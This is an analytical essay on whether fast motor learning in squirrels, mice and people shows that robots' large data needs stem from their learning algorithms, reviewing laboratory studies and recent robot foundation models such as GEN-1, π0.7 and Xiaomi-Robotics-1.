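# Animal and human motor learning as evidence that robots' data needs come from their algorithms

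## The argument from fast motor learning

Motor learning is the improvement of movement through practice, as when a toddler learns to walk or a surgeon learns to operate through a robot's arms. Robots can do it too, using programs that adjust their own settings based on recorded movements or on success and failure, whereas engineers once wrote the rules by hand. Robots usually need far more data for this than people seem to, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that robots' learning methods are inefficient, so a better method could replace much of the data. The question matters outside robotics too, because some forecasters expect AI systems to take over the research that produces learning methods.

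A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar humanoid or robot arm remotely within hours, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026). The robotics company Generalist AI trained its model GEN-1 on half a million hours (about 57 years) of real-world data, according to The Robot Report. These figures are not directly comparable, because the person has already spent decades moving their own arms and has only one machine to master, while the company wanted a broad base for many skills. The company says each new task requires about one additional hour of robot data, according to Remix Reality's *GEN-1 Foundation Model Boosts Robot Reliability and Speed* (2026).

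Roboticists compared robots with children before datasets of this size existed. Mouret, of the French institute Inria, observed that a child may need only a few examples of a concept, and that roboticists can often collect only a few dozen data points. Kaelbling (2020), in *The foundation of efficient robot learning*, called for new algorithms, ideas from natural systems and several levels of machine learning, because data from varied real environments are so expensive. A Stanford student named Garg told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that an hour of human learning would take a robot ten years. All three wanted better algorithms because data were scarce, but in the newer argument the scarcity results from poor algorithms.

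### Terms

*Mobile ALOHA* (2024) describes a robot with two arms on a wheeled base that learned to put a heavy pot into a cabinet. Its *policy*, the learned rule that turns what a robot or animal senses into movement, takes in camera images and joint positions and produces commands for the arms and wheels. Expert operators drove the robot through the task 50 times by *teleoperation*, which means a person controlling a robot remotely. The *learning algorithm*, the procedure that uses data to change a policy, then adjusted the policy until its movements matched the operators'. Training a policy to reproduce demonstrated actions is called *imitation learning*. In *reinforcement learning*, the robot would instead try the task itself, receive a reward whenever the pot ended up in the cabinet, and learn to repeat the movements that preceded the reward.

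A *trial* is one attempt at a task from start to outcome. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), a trial is one attempt to put a mug in a box, with a limit of 18.8 seconds. *Sample efficiency* is how little data a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance. The pot policy succeeded in 85 per cent of its tests after 50 demonstrations, and a learner that needed 500 for the same rate would be less sample-efficient. Any claim about sample efficiency has to state the level, since a learner may need little data to reach 85 per cent but a lot to reach 99.

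A *prior* is whatever makes a learner favour some solutions before it sees data for the task. The inborn spinal circuits that produce the rhythm of walking are a prior, and so is a network design that plans a short run of movements at a time instead of a single one. Earlier learning also creates priors. *Pretraining* is learning from broad data before the task of interest, as GEN-1 did with its half a million hours. *Transfer* is using what was learned on one task to learn another faster. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes an example of transfer in π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. In the model's first training phase, 97.6 per cent of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots working in homes, yet it controls such robots in homes that its training data did not include.

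A *world model* is a learned predictor of what follows an action, and it lets a learner practise without acting. In *Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a small one that covers only the robot's own body. They filmed robots carrying out random commands for two to three hours, then trained a network on the video to predict how each point on a robot moves in response to each command.

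### The five premises

Few writers defend the whole argument. Assembled from its parts, it runs as follows.

1. Animals and people learn new motor skills from few trials.
2. Robots need far more data to learn comparable skills.
3. Data that came from elsewhere, from ancestors or from the learner's own childhood, does not make up the difference.
4. Robots' data needs therefore come from their learning algorithms and priors.
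5. Algorithms and priors are software, so automated AI research could supply better ones.

Premises 1 and 2 can be tested by measurement, although "comparable" is hard to define. A person who wipes a table in an unfamiliar kitchen has shown a more general skill than a policy that wipes the one table it trained on.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Anyone who rejects it can accept both measurements and still conclude that robots are collecting what animals already have. One such view is *evolutionary pretraining*, the claim that natural selection did for animals what pretraining does for a neural network. An animal born with circuits for walking would start with abilities that a robot gains only after extensive training in simulation.

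Premise 4 follows by elimination, but even with data ruled out, bodies, sensors and the amount of computation in a nervous system could matter as well as algorithms and priors. Data and priors may also overlap. A good prior for reaching may come from ancestral experience, in which case "people had more data" and "people have a better prior" describe the same fact. The remaining question is then the practical one of whether engineers must collect equivalent data or can find a shorter way to the same prior.

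The search in premise 5 would have two levels. In the *inner loop*, each candidate algorithm learns a task, such as catching a ball. In the *outer loop*, researchers or AI systems compare the candidates and modify the best ones. If AI systems ran the outer loop and kept improving themselves, the result could be a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI software on roughly fixed hardware.

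### Possible, responsible, and soon

The argument can lead to a claim about what is possible, a claim about causes, or a forecast. These are easy to confuse, but they need very different amounts of support.

The claim that a more efficient learner is possible needs the least evidence. One creature that learns fast is enough to prove it, provided the description of that creature includes everything its fast learning depends on. If people learn quickly because of years of earlier practice, they prove that a learner with that practice can be quick, but this leaves open what a learner without it could do.

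The claim that robots need so much data *because* they lack such a learner requires premises 3 and 4 in full. A better algorithm could help even if the current one is not the main reason robots need so much data. For example, if a robot needs many demonstrations chiefly because its fingers cannot feel, a better algorithm would help, but the robot would still need most of them.

Predicting that someone will soon find such a learning algorithm requires separate evidence about the search. Animals and humans show that one exists but give very little idea of how hard it is to find, and natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to find it.

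### Who argues what

Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in the November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that the way people learn is "a proof that it can be done". He was much more cautious about the causes. He allowed that people may have "some unbelievable prior" for locomotion from their ancestors, and he based his case for better human learning on mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. He also thought that neurons might do more computation than researchers assume, which would make human learning harder to copy. He said only that he had opinions about the missing principle and could not discuss them. Motor skill, the subject of this argument, is therefore one of the areas where its best-known advocate gives evolution the most credit. He did add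 that training a robot in the real world to pick up a new skill as quickly as a person does seems "very out of reach".

In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel makes the causal claim directly about robots, blaming the small size of the robotics industry on AI systems that learn much less efficiently than people. He gives two replies to the argument that evolution pretrained humans. He thinks the genome is too small to hold a pretrained network. He also argues that even if pretraining only catches up with evolution, this doesn't explain why AI systems then need so much training for each further skill, when an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors.

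For robots, the relevant measure is how much data the next skill requires, and the evidence on it is mixed. GEN-1's single hour per task would count against Patel if it held for difficult tasks, but that figure comes from a company. Fox News reported that researchers used a method called Multi-Task Trajectory Transfer to teach a robot arm 1,000 everyday tasks with under 24 hours of demonstrations, or less than 90 seconds per task. The method splits each task into lining up with the object and then handling it, and it reuses what it has stored from earlier tasks. This result weakens premise 2, since the robot did not need much data per task, but it supports premise 4, since a different algorithm reduced the data needed.

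In *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, a survey of what robotics might borrow from the nervous system, Zhang and Deng (2026) state the causal claim most directly. They write that a seven-year-old opens drawers, catches a flying toy and plays the piano, while policies trained on over a million trajectories (recorded movement sequences) from dozens of robots fail at tasks this simple. In their view, the amount of data can't be the whole reason, since all of the child's experience fits into seven years. They attribute the difference to design, but their idea of design includes muscles that set stiffness separately from force, and skin that senses touch over the whole hand. A better algorithm can't give a robot these physical features, so one can accept their diagnosis and still doubt premise 5. Zhang and Deng also call the work a position paper and offer each proposal as a hypothesis.

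Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) states the forecast most clearly. It says AI companies plan to automate AI research first, then have the resulting systems develop a highly sample-efficient learning algorithm. A machine would then need about as much data per task as a person, or less. Purely digital work could produce an algorithm that also suits the physical world, because learning algorithms transfer to new domains better than trained networks do. For example, AlphaZero's algorithm learned both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess plays Go poorly. The essay treats people as a "proof-of-concept" for this kind of learning, much as Sutskever does. Yet Forethought is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match people, and counts on other routes, such as synthetic data, to make up any shortfall.

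Critics of the forecast dispute different steps. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that data efficiency doesn't help where the relevant data does not exist. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* accepts that automated researchers could design better robot algorithms, but points to the cost of testing them on real machines. Generalist AI has meanwhile bet on scale, and its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* presents robot ability as improving predictably with more data and computing power. According to *Physical AI*, the company's evidence is that prediction error falls steadily as data grows. This is weaker evidence than a rising success rate would be.

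### Trials, hours and bits

Comparisons of sample efficiency depend on the unit used to count data. Newcomers to the *Mobile ALOHA* robot approached an expert's speed after three minutes of free practice and five trials per task. The policy for the pot task was trained on 50 demonstrations, ten times as many trials. But each demonstration took only 30 seconds, for a total of 25 minutes, while the newcomers' average time per trial fell from 75 seconds to 36, which puts their total practice between six and nine minutes. Counted in minutes, the policy used about three or four times as much data. Counted in time steps, it used 75,000, a number that would halve if engineers sampled the movements half as often. Neither ratio is enormous, but the newcomers steered the robot using vision and judgement they already had, while the policy had to learn to do the task alone.

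Robots can also learn more from an hour of one kind of data than from an hour of another. *HumanEgo* (2026) studied robots that learn from video filmed from a person's point of view. After 30 minutes of this video, a policy served bread with 95 per cent success, compared with 65 per cent for the same policy design after 30 minutes of teleoperation. The teleoperation data contained more noise and idle time and less variety.

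Estimates of how much experience a person needs to learn to drive depend on whether they include life before the first lesson. Patel estimates that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and Sutskever says 10. Counting all sixteen years of the teenager's life raises Patel's figure to about 140,000 hours, which is 7,000 times as much. Patel accepts the larger total and still says the data behind Waymo's and Tesla's self-driving cars exceeds it by three to four orders of magnitude, though he gives no total for either company.

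Bits measure how much a signal can narrow down what a learner should do. If a trial yields only success or failure, and success has probability *p*, the outcome carries −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits. That is one bit when both outcomes are equally likely and 0.08 bits when one attempt in a hundred succeeds. Naive reinforcement learning, as Sutskever described it to Patel, takes thousands of actions and then receives a single score. A demonstration of the pot task provides far more information, because each of its 1,500 steps has a movement to copy. A person who drops a mug also learns far more than the bare outcome, because they see and feel how it slipped. However, people look less data-efficient when everything their senses deliver is counted. In Patel's example from language, a person meets about 200 million words of text and speech by adulthood, against perhaps 100 trillion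 for a large model, a ratio of 500,000. Including all sensory input raises his estimate for the person to tens or hundreds of billions, and the ratio falls to roughly 1,000 to 10,000.

Zhang and Deng's comparison is just as sensitive to how experience is counted. At 30 seconds each, the length of the pot demonstrations, a million trajectories come to about 8,300 hours. A child who is awake for twelve hours a day has lived through about 30,000 waking hours by the age of seven. On that count the child has had more experience than the robots, so scale could explain part of the gap. GEN-1's half a million hours reverse the comparison, since they are sixteen times the child's waking hours. If Patel is right that even millions of hours of demonstrations have not produced robots able to perform complex, open-ended tasks, datasets of that size support the survey's claim better than the dataset it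 cites.

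## How quickly animals and people learn new movements

Premise 1 is that animals and people learn new motor skills from few trials. In the most direct tests, researchers give a learner something unfamiliar, such as a springier branch or an extra thumb, and count the attempts it takes to improve. Learners often need very few. These results are evidence about robots' data needs only if the learner acquired a new skill, since a robot might also need little data to adjust a skill it already had.

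### Leaping from a bending beam

When a squirrel leaps from a branch, the branch bends and absorbs part of the push. Walking further out shortens the gap, but the branch is more flexible there. In *Acrobatic squirrels learn to leap and land on tree branches without falling*, Hunt, Jinn and colleagues (2021) gave free-ranging fox squirrels three artificial branches of equal thickness, so they could not see which would bend most. The squirrels took off earlier from the more flexible branches, leaving gaps of more than three body lengths. In a model fitted to their choices, flexibility had about six times as much weight as gap distance.

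To study learning, the researchers then had five squirrels leap repeatedly from a thin steel beam, 2.9 times as springy as any take-off point in the first experiment. They measured how far above or below the perch each squirrel's centre of mass was heading. Some leaps were more than half a body length too low, but the error shrank over five trials, mainly because the squirrels changed their launch speed. No squirrel fell. When a leap was off target, the squirrel caught the perch and swung under or over it.

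Five trials is very few, but these squirrels already knew how to judge a gap, leap and grab a perch. Hunt and colleagues call this error-based learning, the recalibration of an existing control policy, and distinguish it from learning a skill. Most of the change was in a single quantity. Their existing skills also made the practice safe, since a squirrel that could not swing around a perch would have fallen instead of trying again with a little more speed.

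In a third experiment, squirrels did something closer to a new movement. When the gap was three to five body lengths, they often pushed off a vertical surface in mid-leap, usually to slow themselves before landing. The researchers had not expected this and call it innovative. Their results show how often squirrels used the move, but not how many leaps they took to discover it or whether they had already done it against tree trunks.

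### Learning a route

Mice in a maze can seem to learn even faster. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), ten thirsty mice each explored a dark labyrinth alone for seven hours. The labyrinth had 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. A port at one dead end released a drop of water and then stayed shut for 90 seconds. All ten mice found the port within 2,000 seconds. Their rate of wrong turns on the way to it fell by about 63 per cent over roughly ten rewards, and late in the night about three quarters of their trips from the entrance to the water had no wrong turns.

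A perfect trip takes six correct choices among three options, or 6 × log₂ 3 ≈ 9.5 bits. The researchers compare this with a common laboratory task in which a mouse turns a small steering wheel one way or the other depending on where a light appears. That task requires only one bit, yet mice need about 10,000 trials over three to six weeks to get about two thirds of the way from chance to perfect performance.

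But the labyrinth is weak evidence about learning new movements, because the mice could already run and turn and only had to learn a route. Rosenberg and colleagues note that in all the tasks they compare, the actions "come naturally" and the hard part is linking them to the right situations.

Mice learned quickly in a labyrinth of tunnels, which resemble their natural home, but extremely slowly when they had to learn an arbitrary rule about a wheel. This difference is evidence about what makes learning fast. The mice in the labyrinth also had nearly identical habits at junctions, such as alternating left and right turns, whether or not they received water. A simulated explorer with just four of these turning biases searched about 87 per cent as efficiently as the real mice. Rosenberg and colleagues think the biases may be innate, which would make them a prior for exploring tunnels.

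The mice also had more experience than the count of ten rewards suggests. A mouse made about 2,000 navigation decisions an hour, and the thirsty mice spent 84 per cent of their time in the maze exploring. *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, a follow-up preprint by Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), uses computer models to suggest that much of the learning happens before the first reward, while the mouse builds a model of its surroundings. If so, counting rewards leaves out most of the data. Some mazes take longer to learn. The 14 mice in *Early Failures Benefit Subsequent Task Performance* took between 3 and 18 days to reach the required standard on their first maze, and those that explored more at the start took fewer days.

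### Reaching against an unfamiliar force

Experiments on people can separate a change in movement from a change in plan. In *Adaptive Representation of Dynamics during Learning of a Motor Task*, Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi (1994) asked eight adults to hold the handle of a light robot arm and move a cursor to targets 10 centimetres away. After some ordinary reaching, the robot's motors began pushing the hand with a force **f** = B**v**, where **v** is the hand's velocity and B is a fixed matrix of four numbers. A hand moving sideways at 0.4 metres per second met a force of about 6 newtons, roughly the weight of 600 grams, which slowed it and pushed it off course. The force was zero when the hand was still, so participants could not feel it before they started moving.

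At first, people's hands veered away and then hooked back towards the target. Each person made 1,000 reaches in four sets of 250, and the paths gradually became almost as straight as before. People improved fastest at the beginning, and by the halfway point they were compensating for the force fairly accurately. If each reach took about 0.65 seconds, as the researchers assumed in their simulations, all 1,000 took only about 11 minutes of movement.

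In each set, the researchers turned the force off for 24 randomly chosen reaches. The hand then veered in roughly the opposite direction, an error called an *aftereffect*. An arm that had merely stiffened would have gone straight, so people must have learned to predict the force and push against it. The aftereffects also appeared in an area to the left where nobody had practised, so people cannot simply have memorised the force at each place.

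Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi modelled the command to the arm's joints as

Î q̈* + Ĝ + Ê − K(q − q*) − V(q̇ − q̇*).

Here q is the actual joint angles, q* is the planned ones, and the dots mark velocity and acceleration. The first two terms predict the forces needed to move the arm itself, and Ê predicts the outside force. The last two terms represent the springiness and damping of muscle, which pull the arm back towards the plan. When the researchers set Ê to zero and switched on the force, the simulated arm made hooks much like the participants'. It produced the aftereffects when they set Ê to match the force and then switched the force off.

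In this model, learning changes only Ê. The researchers assumed that people had already acquired an accurate model of their own arms "through years of practice", and that the experiment added a correction to it. A robot arm that started without the other terms would have more to learn than these eight adults did.

### Reasoning, refinement and retrieval

The force-field participants did not seem aware that they were adapting, but in many other tasks people improve by working out what is going on. *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning* (Tsay, Kim and colleagues, 2024) divides motor learning into three processes that can run at the same time. *Reasoning* is working out which actions lead to which outcomes. *Refinement* is tuning a movement to make it more accurate or less tiring. *Retrieval* is recognising a situation and recalling a policy that has worked in it. Someone learning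 to ride a bicycle has to understand how the handlebars steer, then find the right amount of push for each turn, and eventually respond to a familiar bend without thinking.

Researchers use a standard laboratory task to separate reasoning from refinement. A person moves a cursor to a target, but the computer rotates the cursor's path by 45 degrees. People learn to cancel the whole rotation. If the experimenter then removes the cursor and tells them to reach straight for the target, their hands are still off by about 15 to 25 degrees. This error comes from refinement that they can't switch off, and the rest of the correction came from deliberately aiming to one side. When the computer mirrors the cursor instead of rotating it, deliberate aiming accounts for over 90 per cent of learning, judging by where people say they are aiming.

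Reasoning is also the main source of the sudden early gains. Tsay and colleagues describe an experiment with a 60-degree rotation in which the cursor's feedback arrived 800 milliseconds late, which prevents automatic correction. The average learning curve looked smooth, but some people jumped to the answer, early or late in practice, while others tried 60 degrees in both directions or searched erratically. Refinement is more gradual, and it corrects by about the same amount whatever the size of the rotation. It probably accounted for more of the learning in the force field, given the large aftereffects there, although Tsay and colleagues cite evidence that people use strategies in force fields too.

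People can solve the rotated-cursor task in few trials partly because they are choosing among explanations they already have. They couldn't guess that the cursor is rotated without knowing what a rotation is. Three well-chosen yes-or-no results are enough to identify the right explanation from eight equally likely ones. This may be why people can learn even when told only whether they hit or missed a hidden target zone. Most of the learning in those experiments was also strategic, and doing a second task at the same time severely disrupted it.

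This kind of fast learning is evidence that the learner has a prior and a way to use it, but it doesn't show how much experience the prior required. A robot that adjusted its policy slightly after each hit or miss would lack both the explanations and a way to test them. Better algorithms might provide a way to test the explanations, but the robot would still need a source for them.

### How earlier practice speeds up later practice

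People who meet the same rotation a second time adapt to it faster, an effect researchers call *savings*. According to Tsay and colleagues, savings come from strategy, because people remember how they solved the problem. Automatic correction is weaker the second time. Strategies also carry over well to new targets and to the other hand, while automatic corrections mostly stay close to the direction a person practised. The number of trials a learner needs therefore means little without a record of the learner's earlier practice.

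Practice can help even when the next task is new. *Motor Task Variation Induces Structural Learning* (Braun, Aertsen and colleagues, 2009) uses the example of a cyclist who takes up motorcycling. The cyclist might learn quickly because the two skills need similar settings, leaving little to change, or because of *structural learning*, which means having learned what a whole family of tasks has in common. The researchers tested students in Cambridge and Freiburg, who in one experiment steered a cursor by moving the end of a four-metre pendulum. Practising a variety of related tasks helped the students learn later ones faster.

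Knowing the structure that tasks share would leave less to learn in each new one. A general linear rule that turns hand movement on a flat surface into cursor movement has four adjustable numbers, but a rotation has only one, its angle. Someone who has practised many different rotations, and has noticed that they are all rotations, has one number to find in the next task instead of four. If each number has ten possible values, that reduces the options from 10,000 to 10. *Structure learning in action* (Braun, Mehring and Wolpert, 2010) connects this to "learning to learn" in perception and thought, where people pick out what a set of examples has in common and then learn similar tasks faster.

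Structural learning resembles pretraining followed by transfer, and it gives some support to both explanations of robots' data needs. Earlier practice reduces the number of trials needed on a later task, so a fair comparison has to count the earlier trials too. But the learner also needs an algorithm that can extract the structure, and two algorithms given the same varied practice might not extract it equally well. The trials on the final task cannot show how much the earlier practice and the algorithm each contributed.

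### Unfamiliar bodies

An extra limb is a harder test of premise 1, because nobody has practised moving one. The Third Thumb is a 3D-printed robotic digit worn on the little-finger side of the right hand. Pressing down with the right foot pulls it across the palm, and pressing with the left pulls it up towards the fingers. Clode, Dowdall and colleagues tested it on 596 visitors to a London science exhibition, aged 3 to 96 (*Evaluating initial usability of a hand augmentation device*, 2024). Visitors had up to a minute to get used to the device, then 60 seconds to move as many objects as they could into a basket.

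Four young children could not wear or control the robotic thumb, but 98 per cent of the other 592 visitors moved objects with it. In one version of the task, 333 people picked up pegs using only the thumb, taking a median of 3.5 seconds per peg. In the other, 246 people used it with their own fingers to lift foam shapes, taking a median of 5.3 seconds per shape.

However, the standard for success was low, and Clode and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the tasks for people with minimal training. The thumb is also easy to understand. *Intrinsic somatosensory feedback supports motor control* (Amoruso, Dowdall and colleagues, 2022) describes a laboratory version in which the same toe pressure always moves the motor to the same position. Visitors already knew how to press with their feet, so they mainly had to remember which foot did what and learn how hard to push.

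Children of 11 and under performed worse than older children, who performed worse than young adults. This would fit the idea that people adapt to a new limb using abilities they have built up over years, but Clode and colleagues leave open whether the cause is motor control, attention or something else. They also found weak evidence that musical training or hobbies involving the hands made no difference, so the thumb was probably not easy to use because of finger skill.

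Earlier ability seems to matter more when the task is harder. In *Playing the piano with a robotic third thumb*, a pianist who could already play with ten fingers learned to play with 11 within an hour. Six experienced players and six people new to the piano were also tested, and coordination tests taken beforehand could explain how well individuals played with the extra thumb.

People also improve quickly at controlling robots remotely. Newcomers to the *Mobile ALOHA* robot roughly halved their time per trial within ten minutes of practice, so Patel's estimate that such learning takes hours is cautious, at least for simple tasks. But speed is only one part of the skill, and it does not show whether a newcomer's demonstrations would be as useful for training a robot as an expert's.

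People were partly successful from the start in all these experiments. The teleoperators' first attempts were slow, the first reaches in the force field followed hooked paths but ended near the target, and most visitors could move something with the thumb after a minute. The squirrels never fell. A robot policy that starts from random settings may need many attempts before it succeeds at all. Comparing its total number of attempts with the number of trials a person needs to get from slow to fast would overstate the difference between their learning algorithms.

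### Skills that take years

Violinists and surgeons train for years, even though they start with capable hands and years of experience using them. A violinist who practises two hours a day for ten years accumulates 7,300 hours of practice, or 876,000 attempts if each attempt at a passage lasts 30 seconds. This rough count is close to the million or so robot trajectories that Zhang and Deng contrast with a child's experience.

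Not all of those years go into learning movements. Violinists also learn to read music and hear small errors of pitch, and surgeons learn anatomy and when not to operate. The standard is also far higher than in the experiments above. A beginner can play a recognisable tune on the violin years before reaching a professional level. Long training therefore doesn't prove that people learn movements inefficiently, but it limits premise 1, because people may need few trials to become passable and still need an enormous number to become excellent. Robots in factories and homes will often need to be closer to excellent, because a kitchen robot that drops one plate in ten, for example, would be of little use.

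Nobody can yet calculate from laboratory results how much practice expertise takes. Tsay and colleagues note that researchers have separated strategy from automatic learning mainly in simple tasks, where most of the improvement comes within minutes. Complex skills take hours, days or weeks to learn in the studies they cite, and they suspect that explaining these skills will require new principles. In their account, an expert has stored many policies, each for a particular situation and refined through long practice. A tennis player who instantly picks the right serve for an opponent's position is using data from years of practice.

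Premise 1 is therefore true of adjusting and recombining existing skills. A squirrel can correct its launch speed in five leaps, and a person can combine foot pressure with hand movements to work a new thumb within a minute or two. These experiments don't show anyone acquiring their first skills that quickly, because every participant could already move. Infants, who have much less to build on, probably depend more on the slow process. Tsay and colleagues suggest that children learn to walk mostly through gradual refinement, with little of the reasoning that lets adults improve suddenly.

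## How much data robots need

*Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) reports that three earlier robot systems that learned by imitation averaged about 200 demonstrations per task. Results from a fourth, ALOHA Unleashed, suggest that complex tasks for two arms need about 8,000. In studies the paper cites, monkeys and apes learned to manipulate objects from fewer than five demonstrations. People usually cite figures like these to support premise 2, that robots need far more data than animals to learn comparable skills.

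Since then, developers have started training one model on a very large general dataset, then teaching it each new task with much less data. The total amount of data has risen while the amount per task has fallen, so whether premise 2 looks true depends on which amount one counts.

### How a vision-language-action model learns

A *vision-language-action model* is a network that has already learned to connect images with text, adapted to output movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent one from Physical Intelligence. The developers started with Gemma 3, an image-and-text network with 4 billion adjustable numbers, and attached a smaller network, the *action expert*, to produce movements.

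They then trained the model on recordings. Each robot example contains camera images, the robot's joint positions, an instruction such as "peel vegetables", and the movement that came next. The model learns to reproduce that movement from the rest. It predicts 50 commands at a time, enough for one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, then the model predicts a new set from fresh images.

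Learning the average of the recorded movements would not work. If half the operators reach around a cup from the left and half from the right, the average path goes straight through the cup. Many of these models therefore use *flow matching*, which trains a network to turn random noise into one of the possible movements. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), which describes a model from the electronics company Xiaomi, gives the details. During training, a program mixes a recorded movement **a** with random noise **ε**:

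**m** = τ**a** + (1 − τ)**ε**

The mixture **m** is pure noise when τ is 0 and the recorded movement when τ is 1. As τ rises, **m** changes at the rate **a** − **ε**, and the network learns to predict this rate from the mixture, the images, the instruction and the robot's state. When the robot must act, the program starts with new noise and takes five steps of 0.2 in τ, each time moving **m** in the direction the network predicts. Different noise can lead to different paths around the cup, but each path is complete.

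In *fine-tuning*, engineers collect demonstrations of a single task and continue training from the general model's settings instead of random ones. The new data only has to change what the model already does, much as the people in the force-field experiment only had to add a correction to their model of their own arms.

### Data before the task and data for the task

For the general stage, Xiaomi used over 100,000 hours of movements that people recorded with handheld grippers and wearable cameras in places such as homes, offices and industrial sites. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 50 years to record that much. These recordings involved no robots, so Xiaomi added a second stage of about 10,000 hours, including more than 7,200 on its own robots, to teach the model to control robot bodies and follow commands. Engineers then fine-tuned the model on four difficult tasks,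 using an average of less than ten hours of data for each. The fine-tuned model succeeded 75 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for π0.5, the older Physical Intelligence model.

GEN-1's half a million hours also came from people, who wore low-cost recording devices. Generalist's *GEN-1* reports that, with about an hour of robot data per task, the model succeeded 99 per cent of the time at servicing robot vacuum cleaners, at folding boxes and at packing phones. Its predecessor, GEN-0, averaged 64 per cent, and a version of GEN-0 without pretraining averaged 19 per cent.

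The jump from 19 to 64 per cent is good evidence that pretraining reduces the data needed for a new task, because both figures come from versions of the same model. The jump from 64 to 99 is harder to interpret, because Generalist changed its algorithms as well as adding data. The company also chose these tasks itself and says others it tried did not reach 99 per cent. An hour is also a fair amount of practice, enough to fold about 100 boxes at the 34 seconds per box that older models took.

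In August 2026, Generalist reported needing much less data. Its *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that takes in the last 30 seconds of what the robot senses and does. Engineers can insert a recording of someone doing a task into that window. After one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training, the model succeeded 59 per cent of the time on average across ten tasks such as opening jars and working zips. Training it on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, raised this to 83 per cent. The training took only ten *gradient steps*, small adjustments to the network that reduce its error on a batch of examples, while earlier robot models could take tens of thousands.

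Those ten steps changed the network's settings by less than 0.15 per cent. Generalist compares this kind of learning to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows", which resembles what Tsay and colleagues call retrieval in people. The tasks were short and simple, and the robot failed four times in ten, too often for practical work. But it learned from one demonstration, fewer than the squirrels' five leaps, so the number of trials alone no longer distinguishes robots from animals.

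Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 model can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. In tests by Google DeepMind (2026), the model learned faster than its predecessor on robots not included in its pretraining, and ended with a much higher success rate.

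### More data or better training?

To test the effect of data alone, Xiaomi's researchers trained the same model on about 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of data. With the two smaller amounts, its errors on new examples fell and then rose, a sign that it was memorising its training data. With the two larger amounts, they kept falling, fastest with 20,000 hours. Making the model four times as large had less effect, and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* concludes that the amount of data was probably the main bottleneck. Models with stronger pretraining also succeeded more often on real robots in unfamiliar rooms.

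This is some of the best evidence that robots benefit from scale, but it doesn't refute premise 4. The learning algorithm stayed the same throughout, so the results cannot show how much data a better one would need.

In an experiment with π0.7, Ai and colleagues changed the training method as well as the amount of data. They ranked their laundry-folding demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30, 50 and 80 per cent and on the full set. Some models also received labels giving each demonstration's speed, quality and any mistakes. Adding poorer demonstrations could make a model without labels worse, but models with labels kept improving as the dataset grew, because they could learn from clumsy folding without copying it when prompted for good folding.

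So some of the demonstrations that were useless or harmful under one training method were useful under another. This supports the idea that robots waste data because of how they learn, though people had to write the quality and mistake labels, which are a kind of extra data.

### Unfamiliar tasks and robots

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time on tasks from its training data. On new tasks, or familiar tasks on a robot that has never done them, it succeeds 60 to 80 per cent of the time. The failure rate therefore rises from under one in ten to between two and four in ten. Ai and colleagues also admit that they can't be sure which tasks are new, because similar movements may appear elsewhere in such a large dataset under another label. If some of the "new" tasks were partly familiar, the drop on entirely new ones could be larger.

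Variety in the training data seems to matter here. When the developers removed the fifth of their robot data with the most varied tasks, the model did much worse on short new tasks, while removing a random fifth did far less harm. This resembles the structural learning experiments, where varied practice helped students learn related tasks faster.

Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, calls transferring skills between robot bodies "incredibly difficult". Physical Intelligence tested this by having π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms. The model's folding data came mostly from smaller, lighter arms, and none came from this robot. Operators of the small robot often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but on the large robot the model gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the longer arms better.

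The company then gave the same job to ten of its most experienced teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots but had never folded a shirt with this one. The teleoperators succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time, and the model 80 per cent.

The comparison is unusually fair because both the people and the model knew the task and neither had practised it on this robot. But teleoperation puts people at a disadvantage, since they can't feel the cloth. The test also measured only early attempts, so the people might have improved much faster than the model if both had continued.

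### A thousand tasks from single demonstrations

Multi-Task Trajectory Transfer, the method that Fox News reported, comes from Edward Johns's laboratory at Imperial College London. *On the Effectiveness of Retrieval, Alignment, and Replay in Manipulation* (Di Palo and Johns, 2023) describes an earlier version, in which a robot works out what to do with an object, then where to do it, then how.

In the newer version, Dreczkowski and colleagues store one recording of each task. When someone asks the robot to put a plug in a socket, for example, a program uses the wording of the request to find recordings of that skill, then chooses the one whose object is most similar in shape and position to the object in front of the camera. This step, called *retrieval*, happens once, before the robot moves.

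In the next phase, *alignment*, the program estimates how the socket's position and angle differ from those in the recording, and moves the gripper to the matching starting point. The route doesn't matter, so an ordinary motion planner can choose it. In the last phase, *interaction*, the robot replays the recorded movement relative to the gripper. Adding a task requires storing another recording but no retraining.

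The researchers compared this method with networks that learn from the demonstrations, including one that learns the whole movement as a single policy. Their method did better with three demonstrations per task than any of the others with 50. They then recorded the 1,000 tasks in 17 hours. The robot succeeded in 78 per cent of attempts at these tasks and 68 per cent of attempts at 100 further tasks with unfamiliar objects.

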